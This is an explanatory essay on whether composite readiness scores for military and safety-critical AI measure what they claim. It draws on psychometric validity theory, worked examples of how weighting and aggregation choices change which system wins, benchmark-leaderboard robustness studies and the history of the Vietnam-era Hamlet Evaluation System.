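# Construct validity of composite scores in buying AI for defence and other safety-critical uses

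## What does it mean for an overall score to be valid?

A composite score combines several separate measurements, called component scores, into one number, level or colour. People who buy artificial intelligence (AI) for military and other safety-critical work, where a failure can injure or kill, often see such a score before much else about a product. Construct validity concerns whether the score measures the quality it is named after. American psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology now uses it in voluntary guidance on AI risk. Most of the institutional record on composite scores in defence buying is also American.

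Suppose an army procurement officer is choosing software to find vehicles in drone video, and a vendor's page shows "readiness 82" beside one product. The 82 is the average of four component scores: detection accuracy on a set of stored images, processing speed, resistance to cyberattack and completeness of documentation. The score might justify concluding that the product is ready for service, or only that it is better than a rival that scored 76, or that its vendor has completed most of a checklist. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

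The claim at issue also changes during the purchase. The buyer first writes a requirement, which states what the system must do and in what conditions, then compares offers and selects one. Developmental testing looks for faults and checks specifications while the vendor is still building the system. Operational testing has typical users work with the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. An official then approves it for service and accepts the remaining risk. Once the system is in use, operators rely on it while its software and surroundings change. In real programmes these stages overlap and repeat, but a score of 82 that is good enough for ruling out hopeless offers at selection may still give no grounds for approval.

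### A repeatable score can measure the wrong thing

A score's construct is the property its makers want it to measure, which here is readiness. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement, or a different rater, gives the same score.

A score can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose a vendor's laboratory scores each of three products twice, a month apart. The army then tests all three on a dusty range at dusk and measures the share of vehicles that each one finds.

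| Product | Readiness score, first run | Readiness score, second run | Vehicles found at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 81 | 48% |
| B | 74 | 75 | 71% |
| C | 66 | 66 | 69% |

The two runs never differ by more than a point and they rank the products identically, so the score is highly reliable. But if readiness means finding vehicles where the army will have to find them, the score ranks the worst product first. The reason may be that all the stored images show vehicles at noon. Repeating the laboratory test a hundred times would not reveal this, since every run would use the same images. Reliability is necessary, because a score that varied by fifteen points between runs could not support any conclusion from the eight-point gap between A and B, but it does not show that the score measures readiness, which the officer also needs to know.

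The score does measure performance in the laboratory, and a buyer who wanted to know about that would have no complaint. Validity theorists have disagreed for decades about whether the fault in such cases lies in the score or in the interpretation of it.

### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed the case where a tester has no accepted measure to check a test against. An employer can compare a test meant to predict sales with actual sales, but nobody can compare a test of anxiety with anxiety itself, and a buyer assessing the readiness of new software is in much the same position. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Together with the claim that the test measures the construct,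 this network yields predictions that the tester can check. A failed prediction does not by itself show whether the fault lies in the test, the theory or the design of the study.

Cronbach and Meehl would therefore want the vendor to write down what a readier product does. Perhaps it needs fewer corrections from its operators and loses less accuracy in bad weather. The vendor would then have to show that products with higher scores behave that way. The officer also has to accept the vendor's theory of readiness. If the vendor means that the software is finished and the officer means that it is fit for combat, the vendor's studies establish nothing for the officer, who must validate the score afresh. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that, from the user's side, "the burden of proof is on the test", and that until the evidence is in, the user may treat a score as suggestive but should not base a final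 decision on it. They also required new data after any rescoring, so a vendor who changes the formula behind the 82 has to collect new evidence.

Testers after them commonly divided validity into separate kinds and picked whichever was convenient. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) rejected this and treated all validity as construct validity, a single overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret scores and act on them. Messick applied the idea to scores of objects and institutions as well as people, so it covers scores for software. Two problems threaten the validity of any score. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the assessment leaves out part of the construct, as the 82 leaves out dusk and dust. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to the construct moves the score. The 82 has this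 defect too if a vendor can raise its readiness score by hiring better technical writers and documentation has little to do with fitness for combat.

More controversially, Messick also considered the consequences of using a score when judging its validity. Suppose a unit trusts the 82 and comes to harm. On this account, the harm counts against validity if it traces back to one of those two defects, but harm that results from an accurate score used under a bad policy is a problem with the policy.

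Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offered something closer to a working procedure. What one validates, for Kane, is a proposed interpretation or use, and one does so by first setting out the argument that leads from the observed performance to the decision, and then testing that argument. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, lists the inferences in it as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules. For the 82 they run as follows:

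1. Scoring: the laboratory recorded and combined the product's results correctly.
2. Generalization: another set of test images of the same kind would have given about the same score.
3. Extrapolation: products that do well on the test also do well in the field.
4. Decision: a product at 82 deserves the contract, or the approval, given what a mistake would cost.

In the imaginary example, the argument fails at the third inference, and strengthening the first two would not fix it. Kane's method is useful to a buyer with a limited budget because it shows where to test next. Its weakness is that the person who writes the argument may leave out the premise that matters. Messick made this complaint about an earlier example of Kane's, a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane had examined seven assumptions behind the test, but none concerned the use of a total score,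 which let strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. The officer has the same worry, since high speed and tidy documentation may have raised the overall score to 82 despite poor detection.

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought that all this had made a simple matter complicated. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This makes validity a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has gathered the evidence, and it means research should focus on how the attribute affects the score rather than on correlations with other attributes. Borsboom and colleagues would ask the vendor whether readiness is a single property that product A has more of than product B, and how having more of it raises the score. On their view, a vendor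 who can answer only that readiness is the sum of the four components has not described a measurement, though the total might still be a useful summary.

This last account and the others disagree partly about what can be valid. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *The End of Construct Validity* draws an awkward consequence from that tradition, using the example of phlogiston, a substance chemists once used to explain burning. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then readings of phlogiston were valid in the seventeenth century and became invalid when the theory collapsed. That seems absurd, because there was never any phlogiston to measure. According to *Whose Consensus Is It Anyway*, the problem is that "validity" has two meanings. It can be a factual claim about whether a test measures what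 it purports to measure, or an evaluation of whether an interpretation is justifiable.

The phlogiston case is less damaging than it looks for an officer who has to sign a contract, because the officer can act only on the evidence available that day and can reasonably want a word for how good that evidence is. But the case does show that a claim can be false even when the evidence for it is good, and that many favourable correlations can accumulate for a property that does not exist, as could happen with "readiness".

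A second dispute is about whether validity covers how a score is used. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for what a score means and support for what people do with it are incompatible and should not both be called validity. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the definition in the American professional standards for testing, which includes both interpretation and use. The choice of term makes little difference to a buyer, because an officer who learned that the score of 82 measures readiness perfectly would still have to decide whether 82 is enough.

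### The kinds of evidence

Though they differ over what validity is, these writers leave the officer with a fairly stable list of things to look for.

A valid score first requires a test that covers the content of the construct, so someone has to say what the construct includes. Messick recommends analysing the job and choosing tasks that represent its important parts in proportion to their importance. For the vehicle finder, that means covering conditions such as terrain, season, hour and camouflage. Experts usually judge coverage by reading the test, which can miss how the examinee arrives at the answers. Cronbach and Meehl mention the US Navy's Relative Movement Test, which sounds like a test of one aptitude. A researcher named Lucas showed that it drew on two, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Software can also arrive at its answers in an unexpected way, for instance by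 recognising the road instead of the truck.

Internal structure is the pattern of correlations among the component scores. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, meaning strong positive correlations among the components, "may lower validity". They counted it as evidence for validity only where the theory of the construct predicts that the components should correlate. Mukundan and colleagues add that several indicators can agree because they share the same institutional bias. These warnings matter in procurement because vendors like to report that their components correlate, and buyers tend to find this reassuring.

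Evidence from outside the test is usually more informative. A valid score should correlate with measures of related things and not with measures of unrelated ones, and Cronbach and Meehl use an invented test, X, to show why both kinds of evidence are needed. Test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination, which might mean that X measures either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety reading. Negligible correlations with social class, vocational aims and values rule out the ambition reading. For the score of 82, it would help to find that the score agrees with independent field engineers' ratings and is unrelated to the size of the vendor's marketing budget.

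Correlations with other measures sometimes allow a rough estimate of how much of a score reflects its construct, though few composite scores come with even this much evidence. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which seems to lie between 36% and 84%. The lower bound is shaky because the test and the laboratory task might overlap in something other than creativity.

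A score should also rise when the ability it is meant to measure improves, and not otherwise. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction about coaching from the psychometrician Gulliksen. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test has responded properly, but if it improves only the test score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. When a vendor tunes a product for the stored images, the officer can make a similar, simple check by seeing whether detection in the field also improved.

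Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later result that matters, such as performance in use. It is probably the best evidence a buyer can have, but it has two limits. First, the outcome measure may be no better than the score. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated a patient as rigid because he saw the patient straighten a desk blotter, and it is not obvious why a test should have to agree with that rating. A commander's satisfaction with a system after six months could be an equally weak measure. Second, an accurate forecast does not establish what a score measures. In an example from Mukundan and colleagues, a hiring system accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, and the employer interprets a short predicted stay as a lack of diligence, although people also leave because of bad working conditions.

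Construct validity is still attainable for AI. Mukundan and colleagues point to software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Clinicians define the condition, it leaves visible signs, and researchers compared the software's output with the judgment of ophthalmologists. This evidence supports using the software only for detection. Whether it should guide treatment in a particular clinic requires further study. "Readiness" is much harder to validate because it has no agreed definition and no visible sign.

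### Scores that reflect a property and scores that define one

Which of these kinds of evidence matters most depends on how the construct and the components are related. Five thermometers in one bath give similar readings because the same temperature causes them all. If one thermometer is removed, the others still measure that temperature. Measurement theorists call this kind of composite reflective. Its components ought to correlate, and if one doesn't correlate with the others, the buyer should suspect that component.

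A decathlon total works differently. The rules create it by adding points from ten events, whose results are not produced by a single underlying quantity, and removing the shot put would make it a different contest. Composites like this are called formative. Their components need not correlate, and a component unrelated to the rest may be the most important one to keep, because it carries information that no other component does. Evidence that such a score is valid has to address the choice of components, whether anything essential is missing, and the weights. As Mukundan and colleagues put it, those choices define what the index represents, and statistical fit cannot settle them.

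The 82 looks formative. It is hard to name one property that would produce fast processing, resistance to cyberattack and complete manuals, and a vendor can improve any of them without changing the others. A vendor who defends the score with a statistic of internal consistency is therefore offering the wrong evidence. Even if the four components did correlate across products, the cause could be something like a large development budget. The total fails the test of Borsboom and colleagues, though a single component, such as detection accuracy, might well pass it. The total may still be useful, as a decathlon score is, but decathletes accept the scoring rules beforehand. The officer had no part in writing the vendor's rules, and so has to ask whether the army would have chosen the same four components.

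### Ordinal and interval scales

What a score of 82 means also depends on the type of scale. On an ordinal scale, the levels have an order but no known distance between them. The colours on a dashboard (a display of current scores for decision makers) are ordinal, and so are technology readiness levels, the nine steps engineers use to describe how far a technology has come. Green is better than amber, but by an unknown amount. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so going from 10 to 15 is the same rise as going from 20 to 25. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention.

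A score out of a hundred looks like an interval scale but isn't necessarily one. Suppose that the documentation component has three levels, absent, partial and complete, and that the vendor codes them 0, 50 and 100. Codes of 0, 80 and 100 would keep the same order. For a product with partial documentation, the switch would add 30 points to that component and 7.5 to the average of the four components. That is more than the six-point gap between 82 and the rival's 76, even though the product hasn't changed.

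Requiring proof that scores have interval properties before adding them up, as some theorists do, is probably too strict for reflective composites. In these, many ordered components all respond to one property, so their plain sum usually follows it closely whatever the exact spacing between score levels. A formative composite has no such property for the sum to follow, so its spacing and weights need their own justification.

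## What do averages and weights do to a result?

Whoever builds a formative score such as the 82 has to decide how its parts should go together, because no external fact determines it. The builder chooses components, puts them on a common scale, weights them, combines them and usually sets a cut-off. Each of these choices can change which product wins, even when the test results stay the same.

Suppose the procurement officer has two new offers, system A and system B, and a laboratory has scored both from 0 to 100 on four components. Two of the components are robustness, which is how well the software copes with bad conditions, and security, which is its resistance to cyberattack.

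| | Accuracy | Robustness | Usability | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 90 | 90 | 25 | 75 |
| System B | 74 | 75 | 76 | 75 | 75 |

Systems A and B have the same average score, but few officers would regard them as interchangeable, because A is excellent except when under attack and B is fair at everything.

### Choosing the components

If the builder leaves out security, perhaps because the laboratory has nobody who can test it, A's average rises to 91.7 and B's stays at 75. If the builder leaves out usability instead, B wins 74.7 to 70.0. Adding a component can matter just as much. Suppose the builder splits accuracy into separate scores for cars and trucks, and each system scores the same on both. Accuracy then counts twice in the average, and A leads 79.0 to 74.8.

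The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this double counting, but it does not advise dropping every component that correlates with another. Statistics alone cannot show whether two components are duplicates. In a 2003 index of e-business readiness, for example, the share of firms using the internet had a correlation of 0.88 with the share that had a website, but the two might still be different aspects of adopting the technology.

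*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a clearer case in Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, put 4,576 models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the average double-counted whatever they share. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the overall ranking, but the leading model fell to fourth. Sha and Zhao also found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did, which is a reason to examine a score's components before debating their weights.

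### Putting them on a common scale

Components often come in different units, such as seconds, percentages and counts of faults. A common way to put them on one scale is min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest result to 0 and the highest to 100, and places the others proportionally in between. If the builder takes the lowest and highest results from the offers themselves, A now beats B by 75 to 25, because A gets 100 on three components and B on only one. B's 14-point deficit in usability counts as much as its 50-point lead in security.

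Then a third vendor offers system C, a poor product that scores 20 on accuracy, robustness and usability and 50 on security. C widens the range of scores on the first three components, so B's deficits on them shrink to between 20 and 28 points on the new scale. B now beats A by 82.6 to 75, although neither system has changed.

Limits fixed in advance, for instance in the written requirement, prevent this kind of reversal, but ranks don't. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, at first ordered models by mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. A model's mean win rate is the average share of rivals it beats. A 2025 version used mean scores instead, partly because a win rate depends on which models are in the comparison. Averaging ordinal components, such as technology readiness levels, also requires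 assuming distances between levels that the scale doesn't define.

### Weighting them

On the original scores, A leads by 79.0 to 74.8 if accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and the other three components have 0.2 each. If security has the 0.4 instead, B leads by 75.0 to 65.0. A reasonable person could defend either set of weights. If the other three components share the remaining weight equally, B's total is 75 whatever weight security gets, while A's total falls as that weight rises. The totals are tied when security's weight is 0.25, so equal weights look neutral, but a small change in security's weight decides whether A or B leads. The OECD warns that equal weighting is still a choice of weights and can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing others.

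Published rankings can be just as sensitive to weights. As its worked example, the OECD handbook recalculates a United Nations index of technological achievement for 23 countries. South Korea came fifth with equal weights and second when the weights came from experts comparing the indicators in pairs. Norway's place ranged from fifth to sixteenth across five weighting methods. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks on the leaderboard, a different model came first in 38% of them. That fell to 12% when the weights stayed close to equal.

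Other rankings change little when the metrics or weights do. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial tasks, ranked 13 models by the mean of nine metrics. Dropping any one metric left the top three models the same and the full order almost intact. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 for identical rankings, never fell below 0.974. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which covers investment banking, also found its ranking fairly stable when it changed the importance of its criteria or tripled the weight of one category.

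These results are compatible. If one system is at least as good as another on every component and better on some, no set of positive weights can reverse their order. Weights can change the order only when each system is better on some component, as with A and B. A high tau is less reassuring than it looks to someone buying a single product, because the leader in Sha and Zhao's analysis fell to fourth while tau was still 0.946.

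### Combining them

The arithmetic mean adds the weighted scores. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, and with four equal weights it is the fourth root of their product. Another option is the minimum, which is the lowest component score.

| Rule, with equal weights | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Geometric mean | 66.2 | 75.0 |
| Minimum | 25 | 74 |

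The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, so enough strength on one measure makes up for any weakness on another. A system with three perfect scores and no security at all would also average 75 and tie with B, but its geometric mean would be 0. Even if A had three perfect scores and kept its 25 for security, its geometric mean would be only 70.7, still below B's. The geometric mean also gives a vendor more reason to fix a weak score. Raising A's security from 25 to 35 adds 2.5 points to its arithmetic mean and 5.8 to its geometric mean.

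The geometric mean needs a scale with a true zero. If the laboratory had numbered the same results from 100 to 200, A would trail by less than 3 points instead of nearly 9. Using the minimum stops high scores from compensating for low ones, but it discards most of the information. A system with 74 on all four components gets the same total as one with a single 74 and three perfect scores, and any error in the lowest component carries over in full to the total.

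The OECD also describes a method that compares systems in pairs and adds up the weights of the components on which each does better. The literature calls this method non-compensatory, but it ignores the size of differences, as the OECD acknowledges in its handbook. A is ahead of B on three of the four components, so it wins by 0.75 to 0.25, and it would still win if its security score were zero. In the index of technological achievement, with equal weights throughout, South Korea came fifth by the arithmetic mean, ninth by this pairwise method and sixteenth by the geometric mean.

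Rules also differ in how easily a vendor can exploit them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* found the arithmetic mean among the easiest to shift, because large gains on a few tasks can change the order. Mean win rate was the hardest to shift in both test suites examined. The analysis generously assumed that a developer could reach perfect scores on chosen tasks without scoring lower on others, but the difference between rules remains. Because mean win rate depends on which other systems are competing, a buyer may have to choose between a rule that resists tuning and one that does not depend on the competitors.

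### Setting a cut-off

If the officer requires a total of 75, both systems pass with equal weights. With the extra weight on accuracy, B fails at 74.8, unless somebody rounds the total to 75. Other small changes to the formula matter most for products near the required total.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which sorts countries and other jurisdictions into tiers by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, tested the effect of changing its weights. Moderate changes moved at most two jurisdictions to a different tier. An extreme change moved ten, although the new ranking still correlated 0.957 with the old one. An officer can also set a minimum score for a single component. A minimum of 50 for security excludes A under every set of weights and every rule above.

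### Stated weight and actual influence

A component's influence on the result depends on both its weight and how much it varies among the products, so a component with a quarter of the weight does not necessarily have a quarter of the influence. Suppose a total has two uncorrelated components, each with a weight of 0.5, whose standard deviations are 20 and 5. The variance of the total is 0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 5² = 100 + 6.25, and the first component accounts for 94% of it. Similarly, if all the offers had nearly the same security score, security would hardly affect the choice even with a weight of 0.4. Security matters a great deal between A and B, because B's 50-point lead on it equals A's combined lead on the other three components (21, 15 and 14 points).

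Correlation between components has a similar effect. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work after rescaling all three to the same variance. If teaching and administration correlate 0.7 with each other and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications.

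Paruolo and colleagues measured each component's influence on real rankings by estimating how far the variance of the total would fall, on average, if that component were the same for everybody. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by health, education and income, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income 33%. Holding enrolment fixed would have cut the variance by 81%, and holding income fixed by 84%. The components correlated so strongly that each ranked countries in much the same order, and the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In a Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, but fixing one would have cut the variance by about two thirds and fixing the other by less than a tenth.

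For each of six rankings, Paruolo and colleagues reported the largest gap between a component's weight and its influence, each divided by the corresponding value for the most heavily weighted component. The gap was 0.07 for the 2010 Human Development Index, 0.91 for the Sustainable Society Index and between 0.34 and 0.63 for the other four. This measure somewhat overstates the mismatch, because influence on variance grows with the square of a weight. Squaring alone can produce a gap of up to 0.25 even when components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but all the gaps except the smallest exceed that.

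It is often impossible to give components their stated importance by changing the weights. Of the five rankings that used a weighted arithmetic mean, only the Sustainable Society Index could have done this with positive weights. It would have needed weights of 0.41 and 0.16 for the two components that its makers meant to be equally important.

When two components are negatively correlated, their average may represent neither well. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores correlate at ρ, no positive weights can make their total correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. Among 188 well-known models, a mathematics benchmark and a multi-step reasoning benchmark correlated at −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.5, which would give a limit of 0.87. An average that fairly summarises a broad field of models can therefore be a poor summary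 of a shortlist.

### Testing how much the choices matter

The OECD advises builders to run a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the composite under many plausible combinations of choices and traces the changes to their causes. Builders should vary the choices together, because their effects interact, and publish a range with each rank.

In the handbook's example, the simulation varied the normalisation, the weighting method, the expert who supplied the weights and the rule for combining indicators, and sometimes left out an indicator. On average, countries moved almost three places out of 23. The combining rule alone explained about a quarter of the variation in this average shift, normalisation explained almost none, and interactions between the choices explained about half. The ranking was much steadier if the index's builders were assumed to have agreed on the arithmetic mean, and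 the remaining uncertainty came mainly from the weighting method and the choice of expert. The handbook concludes that an index is unlikely to be robust if its builders disagree about the combining rule. It adds that robustness is not enough to make a composite sensible, since a stable total can still rest on a poor definition of what it is meant to measure.

Some index builders now routinely test how much their rankings depend on the method. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) crosses seven ways of preparing its data with three sets of weights and two combining rules, which makes 42 variants, and adds four rankings based only on ranks. It also compares countries in pairs to find those whose order is the same under every method, which would not be true of A and B.

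A buyer can run the same check on a vendor's score only if they have the component scores and the formula. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which covers a competition for industrial AI agents, warns that rankings from weighted composites can depend on implementation choices that participants cannot see.

### The total as a statement of preference

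The strongest defence of composites treats the total as a statement of what the buyer wants, not as a measurement. It comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well among options with several good and bad features. *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) describes how a confused decision maker can systematically probe their own feelings about trade-offs between those features. In *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, Keeney writes that the resulting model quantifies the preferences of an interested party.

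On this account, equal weights mean that the officer would give up one point of security for one point of accuracy. An officer who would refuse that trade has learned that the weights are wrong. Borsboom and colleagues' objection that a sum of unlike things measures no attribute no longer applies, because nobody claims that the sum measures one. An officer who refuses to add up the scores still has to make the trade-off when choosing between A and B. Writing the weights down at least lets colleagues object to them, and makes it easier to treat the next set of offers in the same way.

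I think this defence works for many purchases, but it has conditions, and safety strains several of them.

 The first is that the preferences must be the buyer's own. A vendor's published total states the vendor's trade-offs, or nobody's.

Averaging raw scores also assumes that equal steps on a component are equally valuable. Ten more points of security are probably worth more to the officer when a system scores 25 than when it scores 80. An analyst can convert each component to a scale of value before adding. Taking logarithms is one such conversion, and averaging the logarithms ranks systems exactly as the geometric mean does. Decision analysis therefore provides no special reason to average raw scores.

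A harder condition to meet is mutual preferential independence, which means that the rate at which the buyer would trade any two components must not depend on the levels of the others. The OECD calls this a very strong condition and gives the example of acidifying pollutants whose combined harm to plants exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The condition often fails for safety because safeguards back one another up. The officer might accept lower accuracy in return for better security if A's display lets operators check every detection, but the same trade could be reckless if they cannot. The rate of exchange between accuracy and security then depends on usability, so no conversion of the separate components will make a simple sum correct.

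Weights must also match the actual ranges of the scores. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another, so "security is 40% of the decision" means little until somebody states how much security is at stake. In the example of A and B, the original ranges behind the min-max scores were 21, 15, 14 and 50 points, so an officer who values every original point equally should give the rescaled components weights of 0.21, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.50. Those weights restore the tie, while equal weights gave A a false lead of 75 to 25.

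Without help, people are bad at adjusting weights to the range of scores. In experiments reported in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, participants changed their weights by less than the theory requires when the range changed. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that weights did not respond to the range at all when people were asked directly about importance. Asking a panel of experts to divide 100 points among accuracy, robustness, usability and security is therefore a poor way to find the officer's trade-offs, unless the experts first see the best and worst scores on offer.

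Safety meets these conditions best within a limited range of scores. The officer can first reject any system that falls below a minimum score for security, or for any other component where failure would be intolerable, and then use a weighted total to choose among the rest. Trade-off rates are more likely to be steady over that narrower range. However, a minimum of 50 rejects a system that scores 49 but accepts one that scores 50, and setting every minimum high may leave the army with its older and possibly more dangerous equipment.

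The weights also depend on whose preferences count. The preface to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* describes its subject as individual decision making, but the people who set the weights are rarely the soldiers and civilians who bear the risk of a bad purchase. Even universal agreement on the weights does not correct errors in the component scores.

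## What does the history of military readiness ratings show?

During the Vietnam War, the United States graded thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets every month. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had asked for the grades to track pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control and away from the communist Viet Cong insurgents. The US armed forces also rate the readiness of their own units, using a different formula. Pacification and readiness are both hard to observe, and officers in the field supply many of the component scores for both, so their misjudgments can affect the total.

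### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. Each month an American officer, the district adviser, filled in a worksheet on every hamlet in the district. The worksheet covered thirty-five topics, according to *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968). Some were indicators, which the adviser graded from A to E. Three groups of indicators dealt with security (such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defence plan) and three with development (such as schools, welfare and public works). Others were problem areas, such as poor drinking water or misconduct by friendly troops. Staff at province headquarters reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where a computer compiled them.

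A hamlet's overall grade ran from A (completely pacified) to E, with a further category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. To compare ratings, Pool and colleagues converted the letters to numbers, from 5 for A to 1 for E, and averaged them. Because such an average is compensatory, a hamlet with D in all three security groups and B in all three development groups would get 3, the same as a hamlet with straight Cs.

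US officials used the hamlet ratings to follow the war across the country, but lower headquarters used them much less. Pool and colleagues found that, with one exception, the staffs of the four military regions used them mainly for briefings, and some officers there distrusted them. Hamlet security was also one of the factors the Air Force used to allocate pre-planned bombing missions each week, so a rating could influence where bombs fell. In a later version of the system, an algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions, and its cut-offs meant that two very similar hamlets could receive different ratings.

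The Army hired Pool and colleagues, through a private contractor called the Simulmatics Corporation, to find out whether the grades could be trusted. Teams of officers and civilian analysts interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of those districts, Vietnamese university students separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets. The analysts then graded the hamlets by the system's own criteria in three ways: from the villagers' answers, from the hamlet chief's answers, and from a selection they made from both sets of answers. The study correlated each of these three sets of grades with the advisers' grades.

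| Source of the comparison grade | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | not available | not available |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts' selection | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Squaring these figures shows that the advisers' security grades shared 28% of their variation with the chiefs' or the analysts', while their overall grades shared 0.5% with the villagers'. Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the system "basically sound as a reporting device" for the country and its regions, down to the district. Part of their case was that most overall grades came within one letter of the independent ones. The advisers' grades came that close to the villagers' in 68.9% of hamlets, but Pool and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced 66.8%. Coming within a letter was easy because the advisers gave more than four fifths of the sampled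 hamlets a B or a C.

Some of the disagreement was not the advisers' fault. The villagers' interviews covered only sixteen of the thirty-five topics. Pool and colleagues point out that errors in the comparison grades also lower a correlation. So does a narrow sample, and this one was narrow because it was too dangerous for the interviewers to enter any hamlet in the two worst categories. Agreement would probably have looked closer with those hamlets included, since few people would mistake a Viet Cong stronghold for a pacified hamlet.

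However, the correlation with the hamlet chiefs may make the system look better than it was. Eighteen of the 40 advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources, so the two grades sometimes depended on the same person's word. Advisers who thought their district's security was low also tended to see less of their districts firsthand. Of these 11 advisers, 7 visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with 6 of the other 28.

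Knowing some Vietnamese seems to have helped the advisers. For 14 of the 16 with language training, the average district grade was within one letter of the analysts' grade. This was true for only 6 of the 12 without training, and the other 6 were all too optimistic by the analysts' standard. These numbers are small, and the advisers with language training may have differed from the rest in other ways.

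### Reliable, but as a measure of what?

Pool and colleagues recognised that they had studied reliability rather than validity. They wrote that validity meant comparing observations with "some absolute criterion of truth", and that it was "impossible to prove" because there was no such criterion for pacification. Yet Cronbach and Meehl had written about measures that lack such a criterion thirteen years earlier. A study that followed their approach would have started with what ought to happen in a pacified hamlet, perhaps that officials dare to sleep there or that villagers warn the government about ambushes. It would then have checked whether these things happened more often in hamlets with better grades.

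Some of Pool and colleagues' findings bear on validity. Advisers' grades for the government's response to "popular aspirations" correlated only 0.05 with grades based on what the villagers themselves said. The correlation was higher for education, at 0.27, probably because anybody can count pupils and classrooms. But some advisers complained that the worksheet seemed to give credit only for government schools, although private schools operated throughout the country. Leaving out private schools is what Messick calls construct underrepresentation if the worksheet was meant to measure the hamlet's welfare, but perhaps not if it was meant to measure the government's reach. The worksheet's designers needed to decide which of these they wanted to measure.

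Even the trend in ratings was hard to interpret, because an analyst in Saigon could not tell from the ratings alone whether a hamlet had become safer or its adviser better informed. Pool and colleagues argue that the advisers' optimism does not affect the trend, which is true if the optimism is constant. But advisers were replaced, and half of the new ones changed some of their predecessor's ratings in their first month. Revisions to the system also affected the ratings. The share of advisers who changed any ratings ranged from 68% to 91% in June 1967, just after a revision, and in most regions it fell to between 17% and 55% in later months. Pool and colleagues suggested that advisers put an asterisk beside a new rating when their opinion had changed but the hamlet hadn't.

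Later versions also made monthly trends difficult to interpret. According to *Hamlet Evaluation System Files (HAMLA), 1967-1969*, the US National Archives' guide to the surviving data, advisers made some evaluations only once a quarter, and the files repeated them in the months between. Part of the apparent stability therefore came from repeated evaluations. The guide describes the system's purpose as measuring security, whereas Pool and colleagues describe it as measuring pacification.

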